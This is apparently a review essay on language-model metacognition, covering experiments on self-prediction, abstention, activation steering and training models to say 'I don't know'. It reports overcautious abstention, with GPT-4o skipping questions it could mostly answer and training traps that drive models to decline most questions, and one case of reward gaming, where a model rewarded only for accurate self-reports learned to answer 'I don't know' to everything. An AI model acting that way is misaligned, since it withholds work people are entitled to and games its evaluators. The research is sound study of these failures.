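Two studies of newer models suggest that they make little use of private information about themselves when they describe themselves. One of these, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer specific questions. When one model said yes and another said no, the confident one was hardly more likely to do better, and the small difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for some models being better overall. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because reasoning models were solving the problems before saying whether they could.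 This resembles a monkey judging by its own hesitation, because in both cases an observer could use the same evidence.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their models predicted their own behaviour in nine evaluations, one of which measured how well they did in different subjects. Even when the researchers showed a model the exact questions, other sources predicted its results in those subjects about as well or better:

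| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual results |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.83 |

Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in these results was specific to a single model. The models mostly find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge could add very little to their predictions. It could have added more in the other evaluations, but across all nine, models still predicted themselves no better than they predicted AI agents in general.

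These two studies rely on self-reports, which Ackerman wanted to avoid, so they don't refute the Delegate Game. They do show how much models share a sense of what is difficult, which topic and question length can't fully capture. Ackerman's data would allow a much stronger control, because all the models took baseline tests drawn from the same collections. One could test whether Claude's delegations predict its errors after controlling for how many other models missed the same question. This test would be strict, since it would also remove any private signal about facts that most models lack. It would be best to look at the questions on which the models disagree, as Ashuach and colleagues did.

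Even a clear success there might not convince everyone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two other kinds of introspection experiment and found that in one of them, classifiers with access only to the input could match the models' reports. They argue that introspection requires a model both to have privileged access to its own state and to represent that state as a state. A simple rule that delegates whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold would meet the first requirement but not the second. Kiani and Shadlen said much the same of their monkeys, but they had recorded the neural activity, whereas Ackerman infers the signal from token probabilities at baseline. Experiments on abstention can go further by changing a model's internal activity directly, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

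## Language models allowed to abstain

Most animal experiments could only show that confidence and opting out are correlated. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether low confidence causes a language model to abstain in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

They took questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Ackerman also used, and had another model write three wrong options for each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The right answer, Michael Sugeno, appears beside Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases:

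1. The model answered 1,000 of these questions and had to pick one of the four options.
2. It saw the same 1,000 questions with abstaining as a fifth option.
3. The researchers gave it 500 of the questions again, still with the fifth option, while they altered its internal activity.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

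Like Ackerman's baseline test, phase 1 takes the place of forced trials. The main results come from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's internal activity, so for phase 3 the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

### What GPT-4o skipped

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and skipped the other 56.6%. It was therefore right on 69.1% of the questions it attempted, a chosen-forced advantage of 5.4 percentage points.

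The formula for declined trials gives its likely accuracy on the questions it skipped. If its answers would have stayed the same, this is (0.637 − 0.300)/0.566, or about 59.5%. GPT-4o skipped more than half the test and would have got six in ten of those questions right. Out of 1,000 questions, the split looks like this:

| If forced to answer | Attempted | Skipped | Share skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
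| Right (637) | 300 | 337 | 53% |
| Wrong (363) | 134 | 229 | 63% |

The assumption that answers stay the same is only roughly true. In phase 2, GPT-4o's top choice among the four real options was the same as in phase 1 on 82% of questions. But the changes would have to be large and mostly in one direction for the model to have chosen well which questions to answer.

The model had better information available. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen option in phase 1, after rescaling the probabilities to match how often it was right. They report how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and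 1 is perfect.

The main text reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o alongside the rescaling, which the researchers fitted on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The supplement reports an AUROC of 0.746 for the phase 1 questions. All four models in the study show a similar drop, which is too large to be due to chance in sampling the questions, so the two figures may come from different calculations. The lower figure is the fairer comparison because it covers the questions that GPT-4o later skipped.

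GPT-4o was right on 69% of the questions it chose to answer. If it had instead skipped the 566 questions on which it was least confident, it would have been right on about 82% of the rest with an AUROC of 0.746, and about 94% with an AUROC of 0.90. These estimates assume that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. Its actual choices separated right from wrong answers about as well as a signal with an AUROC of 0.57.

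### Confidence against its rivals

GPT-4o's abstentions weren't random, however. To find out what they followed, the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements at once:

**Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty + β₃ × retrieval + wording)**

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and each β shows how much one measurement matters when the others stay fixed. Three of the measurements are rivals to confidence:

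- *Difficulty* is the share of 20 further runs, with the options reshuffled, in which GPT-4o got the question right.
- *Retrieval* is how closely the question matches the opening text of Wikipedia articles that a search for it brings up.
- *Wording* stands for ten numbers that summarise the question's topic and phrasing, taken from a model that turns sentences into vectors (embeddings).

On a common scale, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the next strongest predictor. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions.

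This is good evidence against a simple surface rule, such as skipping questions about obscure awards. But like Ackerman's controls, the regression removes only what its measures capture. The Wikipedia search failed on 320 of the 1,000 questions, which then scored zero, and the ten wording numbers account for 23% of the variation in the full vectors.

A bigger gap is that the retrieval and wording measures describe only the question, not its four options. The researchers found no trace of Gemma's later confidence in its internal activity at the end of the question. The signal appeared only after Gemma had processed the options. Some lists are easier for any reader because they include implausible options, such as the Golden Gate as the winner of an award. A model that abstains when two names look equally plausible may be using a public cue. Another model's confidence on the same lists would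 have been a good control for this.

More surprisingly, a question's difficulty, measured by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 attempts, hardly predicted whether the model would skip it. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 towards 1, difficulty alone scored 0.019 and confidence scored 0.106. Even 0.106 is low, so most of the variation in what GPT-4o skipped remains unexplained.

In a separate prompt, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its phase 1 answer and asked how likely it was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.546). Yet they predicted its abstentions almost as well as the probabilities did, and in all four models the two measures together predicted abstention better than either alone. GPT-4o's abstentions may therefore depend partly on whatever these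 ratings reflect, which would help explain why it skipped so many questions it could have answered.

The researchers suggest that the reports reflect a second, evaluative kind of confidence, formed by assessing an answer instead of producing one, but they say their results don't establish this. A less interesting possibility is that certain questions make a model cautious in general, so it gives low ratings and abstains regardless of what it knows.

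### Steering Gemma towards an answer

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. In activation steering, researchers add another list, called a steering vector, to shift the model's state in a chosen direction. If confidence causes a model to answer, steering Gemma towards high confidence should reduce abstention, and steering it towards low confidence should increase it.

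To find the direction, the researchers took phase 2 trials on a separate set of questions and kept only those that Gemma had answered correctly. For each trial they calculated a margin:

**margin = highest probability among the four answers − probability of abstaining**

They chose 25 trials with large margins and 25 with small ones, balanced so that Gemma had picked each option position about equally often. The steering vector is the average internal activity on the large-margin trials minus the average on the small-margin trials. Gemma answered all 50 correctly, so the vector can't simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

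Gemma abstained on about 28% of the 500 test questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Steering hardly changed how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. As it went from answering a third of the questions to nearly all of them, its accuracy on those it attempted fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Assuming its answers to the original third did not change, Gemma got about 51% of the added questions right, though it had skipped them at the low-confidence end of the steering range.

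Kumaran and colleagues then studied how the vector produced its effect, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through each possible route. The analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers. It attributed another 26.2% to a change in the decision rule, meaning that Gemma abstained more or less often at the same level of confidence. The researchers conclude that confidence signals play a primary role in causing abstention.

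That conclusion goes further than the method allows, because the method measures the main route by the change in the margin. Gemma always gives the reply with the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when its margin is below zero. The analysis therefore shows that steering changed Gemma's choices by changing the numbers that determine them, which would be true of almost any successful intervention. It doesn't distinguish between Gemma becoming more confident in its answer and Gemma becoming less inclined to choose 5.

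The steering vector has the same weakness, because the researchers also built it from the margin. In their defence, the two groups of trials differed more in confidence about the answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). But the five probabilities must add up to one, so a change in one affects the others.

Without steering, Gemma's average probability was 0.37 for its best answer and 0.25 for abstaining, the fifth option. If a steering vector did nothing but lower the probability of abstaining to 0.05, the freed probability would spread proportionally over the four real answers, and the best one would rise from 0.37 to 0.47. Gemma would look more confident, although the relative probabilities of the four answers hadn't changed. The researchers found that confidence in the answer rose as the probability of abstaining fell, and a vector like this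 would produce that pattern too.

A cleaner vector would come from phase 1, where there was no fifth option and low confidence could only mean doubt among the answers. The researchers preferred phase 2 because a vector should come from the context in which it will be applied. This is common practice in steering, but here it builds the abstention response into the vector that is supposed to explain it. The causal claim would be much stronger if a phase 1 vector also raised and lowered abstention and vectors in random directions did not. So far, the experiment shows only that Gemma has an internal direction that controls how readily it abstains.

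### Stated thresholds

In phase 4 the researchers told GPT-4o to choose an answer, rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without writing the number down, and give the answer only if the rating was above a threshold. Otherwise it had to reply "5", which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They ran all 1,000 questions at each of 11 thresholds.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it would skip. This is a better result than Moon's small models gave, since their abstention rate hardly moved with the threshold. However, GPT-4o followed its own version of the rule. The fitted equation puts the point at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

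**threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6**

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this comes to about 46%, so GPT-4o would abstain on most such questions at a threshold of 50%, where the instruction was to answer. The prompt attached no cost to asking for advice, which may explain some of this excess caution. The caution didn't achieve much either, as each 10-point rise in the threshold improved accuracy on attempted questions by only about one percentage point.

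The other models weighted confidence differently. DeepSeek came close to the instructed rule, with an even point of 76% at 80% confidence. The original prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Because they chose the prompt for its response to the threshold, they were almost certain to find such a response, but this doesn't explain why Gemma's phase 1 confidence predicted which questions it skipped.

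### A fifth option beside the other four

In every phase with an opt-out, the model chose an answer by giving its digit and could abstain only by giving the digit 5. As in Ackerman's multiple-choice game, response competition could explain the result, because a model with a constant tendency to choose 5 would abstain whenever its tendency to choose each answer was weaker. Ackerman partly addressed this with the decision-only version of the Delegate Game, but Kumaran and colleagues have no equivalent.

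One of their supplementary results counts against the simplest form of the explanation. They trained a classifier to predict Gemma's phase 2 abstentions from its internal activity in phase 1, when it could not abstain. The classifier still worked well, with an AUROC of 0.75, after they allowed for the probabilities of all four answers. If the strength of 5 never varied, only those probabilities should have mattered. Something else about the question must have made Gemma more or less likely to abstain, and the researchers don't know what it was. It seems unlikely to have been information about whether the answer was right, since a similar classifier trained to detect correctness added nothing once they had allowed for the two measures of confidence.

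Another problem is that the wording of the phase 2 prompt gave the fifth option two meanings, "I don't know" and "none of these". The prompt included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and that it was better to be safe than sorry, but every question had a correct option.

A model might wrongly recall that a particular chemist won the award, fail to find that name on the list and choose 5. It would be confident in a false belief, but its low probability for each listed name in phase 1 would look like uncertainty. The experiment was meant to test the model's judgement of its own knowledge, and this abstention would instead reflect a judgement about the list. The phase 4 prompt omits the warning and is directly about confidence, so it offers better evidence on this point.

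### When the right answer really is missing

Several recent benchmarks make the warning true by deleting the correct option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this to 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. Choosing any of the nine remaining options lost a point, abstaining scored zero, and a correct answer would have scored four. Under the payoff formula, a model should pick an option only if it gives that option at least a 20% chance of being right.

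To exclude questions a model couldn't answer, Kim and Jung looked at those it had solved in all three of its runs on the original version. When the right answer was removed, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%, and the small GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%. Changing the penalty made little difference. Perhaps it shouldn't have, because a model that has worked out the answer and can't find it among the options has no reason to guess at any of the penalties tested.

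The prompt's wording mattered far more. Models chose invalid options much more often when the prompt only stated the penalties than when it also included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. With that instruction, the rate for Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from 31.2% to 9.1%, and all six models in the comparison improved by more than 7 percentage points. A sentence like the one in GPT-4o's phase 2 prompt can evidently change how often a model abstains on questions it knows how to answer.

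These benchmarks and the ordinary opt-out test reward abstention for opposite reasons. To reject a list with no right answer, a model needs to know the subject well enough to see that every option is wrong, whereas in an opt-out test it should abstain because it doesn't know the answer. A high score on one therefore needn't predict a high score on the other.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, compared both situations using 194 questions from research on the Arctic. Each question appeared once with its right answer and once with another wrong option in its place, and models could abstain in either version. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0.0% to 63.0% across eight models. Removing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically reliable in just two models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's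 Claude Fable 5.1. Most abstentions were evidently not a response to a missing answer. (Models wrote and checked the questions without any review by Arctic scientists, so some of the caution may have been wise.)

Astra had the highest abstention rate. The published figures imply that, with the right answer available, it got about 34% of questions right and 3% wrong and skipped the rest. That is about 92% accuracy on the questions it attempted, but it doesn't show that Astra knew which questions to skip, because the benchmark has no forced condition. If Astra had been made to answer every question, it could have scored anywhere from 34% to 97%. A score of 34% would mean it had skipped only questions it would have got wrong, while a score of 92% would mean its choices were no better than skipping at random.

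### Forced and free accuracy in newer models

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, report the missing comparison for six models on a set of hard tasks. The models first had to answer everything. They could then abstain, either with no further guidance or after a prompt to reflect on their confidence, their ability and the effort the task would take. The last two columns give accuracy on the questions each model attempted:

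| Model | Forced | Free to abstain | Free, after reflecting on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 mini's advantage of 6.3 points is close to GPT-4o's 5.4, but it seems to have been much more selective about which questions it skipped. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of skipped questions that the model would have failed with the share of its failures that it skipped. If we again assume unchanged answers, GPT-5.2 mini's F1 score of 0.387 and its accuracies imply that it skipped only about 16% of the questions and would have got about one in twenty of those right. GPT-4o skipped 57%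 and would have got most of them right.

This looks like much better self-monitoring, but both the models and the tests differed. GPT-4o was given only short factual questions in the same format. The hard tasks came from eight domains, including coding, science and understanding other people, and the reported accuracies combine them all. A model could therefore do well by skipping the kinds of task that language models usually fail, much as the clock-watching subject skipped every test after a long delay. Comparing forced and free accuracy within each task would show how much of the advantage remains.

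Reflection probably improved some of DeepSeek's answers as well as its choice of which questions to attempt. To go from 38.2% to 53.4% through that choice alone, it would have had to skip at least 28% of the questions and be right to skip every one. That would have given it an F1 score of at least 0.63, and skipping more would have raised the score further. Its actual score was 0.479. A forced condition with the same reflection prompt would separate the two effects.

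Gemini 3.0 Flash gained almost nothing from being allowed to abstain, and its F1 score was 0.037. It kept answering even though the ratings it gave before attempting a task helped predict whether it would succeed. Those ratings became more informative when it reflected on effort and ability.

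## Language models trained to express uncertainty

Developers can train a model to admit ignorance by rewarding "I don't know" when the model would otherwise have been wrong. The model then gets immediate feedback on every hard trial, which Smith's group tried to withhold from its monkeys. If the model usually gets questions about medieval treaties wrong, it may learn to decline any question about treaties without checking whether it knows the answer.

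### What a three-way reward can teach

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a right answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100, the penalty the paper suggests for medical diagnosis.

Suppose λ is 1 and the training set has 50 questions about films and 50 about medieval treaties. The model knows the answer to 35 of the film questions and 15 of the treaty questions, and gets the rest wrong if it tries. Here are three policies it could learn:

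| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer films, decline treaties | 35 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Answer only what it knows | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Deciding by topic whether to answer works much better than answering everything, and it may be far easier for the model to learn than consulting its own knowledge. The model would also score well on the usual measures. It is right on 70% of the questions it attempts, compared with 50% if forced to answer them all. If it had to state its confidence, it could say 70% for every film question and 30% for every treaty question, which would exactly match its accuracy on each topic. Those numbers would also separate its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70.

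The policy fails when the topic doesn't reliably predict whether the model knows the answer. If the model gets 100 questions about silent films and knows only 20 of the answers, it will answer all 100 and score −60.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with λ at 1. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. If seven replies are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is −0.875, so "I don't know" becomes more likely, probably on similar questions too. Across four sets of questions, a small Llama model's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

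The same reward can make a model far too cautious. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores highest. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. When a group has only two different scores, the size of the gap between them cancels out. When Gao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with this reward, it abstained on 83% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset. Wei and colleagues' figures for the same model, reward and dataset imply 51.5%, so the outcome depends heavily on other details of the training.

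Gao and colleagues instead make the reward depend on whether any of the model's replies to a question is right. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions lose 1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors lose 1. They first train the model on part of the data with an ordinary reward for right answers only, so that it practises answering before it learns to abstain.

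They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and tested it on general trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science questions as well. The first two columns show the model before this training, when it rarely abstained:

| Test | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (training source) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
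| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 27.1% | 67.9% | 8.6% | 23.5% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 55.8% | 43.9% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 81.7% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 9.1% |

Gao and colleagues ran no forced trials on the abstaining model. They did train another copy with a reward for right answers only, and it never abstained, so its scores can serve as a rough substitute for forced accuracy. Using those scores in the formula for declined trials, we estimate that the abstaining model would have got 25% to 38% of its declined questions right, depending on the test. It got 72% to 89% of the questions it attempted right. The estimate is only rough because the two copies had different training, but it suggests that the model chose well which questions to decline, even on new subjects and in a new format.

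A habit of declining certain topics from the training set does not easily explain this. A broader habit, such as declining questions that contain rare names or technical terms, could still work in both biomedicine and trivia. The reward depends on the model's own success, as it did for the model that relied on topic, but neither scheme controls which features the model uses to predict that success.

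A supervised method called R-Tuning transferred much worse. In Wei and colleagues' version, the researchers sample 256 answers to each training question, replace the correct answer with "I don't know" if none of the samples is right, and train the model to imitate the resulting answers. When Gao and colleagues tried R-Tuning on Llama, the model declined 57% of Natural Questions and 88% of the science questions, even though it had answered 82% of the science questions correctly before training. Some of Brown's monkeys also declined far too many easy tests when the task changed.

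Other researchers have also tried to match the reward for abstaining to what the model knows. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward on the model's estimated chance of answering each question correctly. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it using the model's other replies. This method beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, so tailoring the reward doesn't guarantee better abstention on unfamiliar material.

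### Teaching a model to state its confidence

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to report confidence in two ways. In one task, the model answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. In the other, it was given two questions, picked the one it was more likely to get right, and then answered both.

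The researchers decided what the model should say by asking it each question ten times and counting how many replies matched the most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. In their illustration, an answer given in eight of ten replies might have only a 35% chance of being right, so the model learned to report about 0.35. For the comparison task, the correct choice was the question whose replies agreed more.

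This method gives different labels to questions on the same topic. An earlier method gave every question of the same type the same label, which strongly encouraged the model to learn the type and ignore its knowledge of the particular question.

The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. The researchers then tested the models on common misconceptions, medicine and law. These are GPT-4.1-mini's AUROCs when it had to rate its confidence:

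| New subject | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training the model to rate its confidence improved its ratings in all three new subjects, by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.17 in the subjects used for training. Its answers were about as accurate as before, so better answers don't explain the improvement. Its ratings also moved closer to its actual accuracy in medicine and law, but further from it on misconceptions.

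Training the model on either confidence ratings or confidence comparisons improved only the task it was trained on. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. If it had learned to read a single signal of its own certainty, it would probably have used that signal in both tasks.

But the tasks also differ in timing. The model rated its confidence after giving an answer, but chose between two questions before answering either. It may have learned to judge an answer it had already given, a skill that would not help with the comparison task. In a fairer test of transfer between formats, the model would answer both questions first and then say which answer was more likely to be right.

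Joint training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best ratings in every new subject and improved its comparisons. Llama's ratings also improved, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. Joint training may therefore encourage a shared signal in one model and interfere with it in another.

The study doesn't control for surface cues either. The law test combined 25 tasks, for example, so a model could have raised its score by giving lower ratings to the harder tasks. Training on ratings gave an AUROC of 0.63 on law, lower than the 0.70 that the film-and-treaty model got from topic alone.

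### Asking "Do you know?"

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer to it. The model therefore had to say yes or no without seeing its own answer. Their main measure is

**d′ = z(yes when right) − z(yes when wrong).**

The two quantities in brackets are the share of correctly answered questions on which the model says yes and the same share for incorrectly answered questions. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If a model says yes equally often in both cases, d′ is zero.

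The measure d′ corrects for a general tendency to say yes. Gemini 3 Flash's yes and no answers matched its results on 90.7% of the trivia questions, the highest figure in the main comparison. But it got 92.7% of the questions right, so it would have matched more often by always saying yes. Its d′ was only 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

During training, the model earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no about whether it knew the answer matched the result. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and then correctly report that it didn't know. The point for a right answer gave it an incentive to keep answering well.

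The researchers trained the models with an evolution strategy. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy on both questions, and moved the original model's weights towards those of the best copies. Qwen2.5 3B's d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 after training. The published figures imply that the model said yes to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and to 71% and 31% afterwards.

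That is a large improvement in discrimination, but d′ doesn't correct for difficulty. A model that says yes to every film question and no to every treaty question would say yes to 70% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Its d′ would be 1.05, slightly higher than any in this experiment.

Park and colleagues recognise that a model could learn which topics it is good at, so they tested the trained models on three other sets of general-knowledge questions. The d′ rose for all three models on every set. The smallest model's d′ also rose in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, although it had been trained in English. All three models improved on the multiple-choice science questions. These results are evidence against the models relying on habits tied to one dataset or to English wording. They are weaker evidence against the models judging by how obscure the subject of a question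 is, since little-known people tend to be little known whichever quiz they appear in. It would have been useful to test whether another model could predict the same successes and failures from the questions alone.

Correcting for a tendency to say yes can also hide how misleading the model's reports are. In Chinese, the trained model's d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29, but the published figures imply that it claimed to know roughly 97% of the answers, and it got 6% of them right.

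The effect of training transferred to a new format better than in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Park and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I don't know" to the ordinary question, which they had not done in training. The 3B model's choices to answer or abstain matched its results on 78% of questions, up from 60%, and the smaller and larger models in the main comparison also improved. The change of format was smaller than in Steyvers and colleagues' study, because both formats involve a single question and require no visible answer beforehand. The match rate also isn't corrected for how readily a model abstains.

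Park and colleagues also tried R-Tuning on a 1.5B Qwen model. The trained model did very well on the method's own measure of abstention, but its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The figures imply that it almost never said yes when asked whether it knew an answer, probably because it had learned to deny knowledge in general. A fall in d′ based on so few yes answers is weak evidence that training damaged the model's ability to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't.

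### Teaching the model invented facts

For a monkey, a new stimulus is one the experimenter hasn't shown it before. If a language model was trained on much of the public web, its training data may include any published question, along with the answer and people's comments on how hard it is. A question that wasn't used in the confidence training can therefore still be familiar to the model from its original training.

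One solution is to ask about people and events that don't exist. The medical test used by Steyvers and colleagues includes fictional cases for which "don't know" is the right answer. These are like Hampton's trials with no sample, since there is nothing to remember. They have the same weakness, because a model could pass by declining to answer whenever a name looks strange.

The experimenter can address this by teaching the model some invented facts and leaving others out. All the names are then equally strange to an outsider, but the model should know only the facts it was taught. Hampton recommended this kind of control over knowledge, which is much easier to achieve with a language model than with a monkey.

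Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about made-up events. They trained the 1.5B Qwen model on half of the questions and their answers, which raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then used only real trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge, so it got no feedback on whether it knew the fictional answers. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model's judgments were based on its own knowledge.

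The other published figures make this hard to accept. After the second stage of training, the model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, so if it had always said no when asked whether it knew the answer, it would have matched its results on 48.91% of them. It actually matched them on 48.97%. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model said yes to fewer than one question in a thousand, even though it had learned about half of the answers.

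A higher yes rate could also reflect familiarity, because the model had seen the questions it was taught and might recognise them without being able to recall the answers. The experimenter could test this by teaching the model other facts about the same invented people, so that the names became familiar but the answers did not. A model that judged by familiarity would then claim to know answers it had never been taught.
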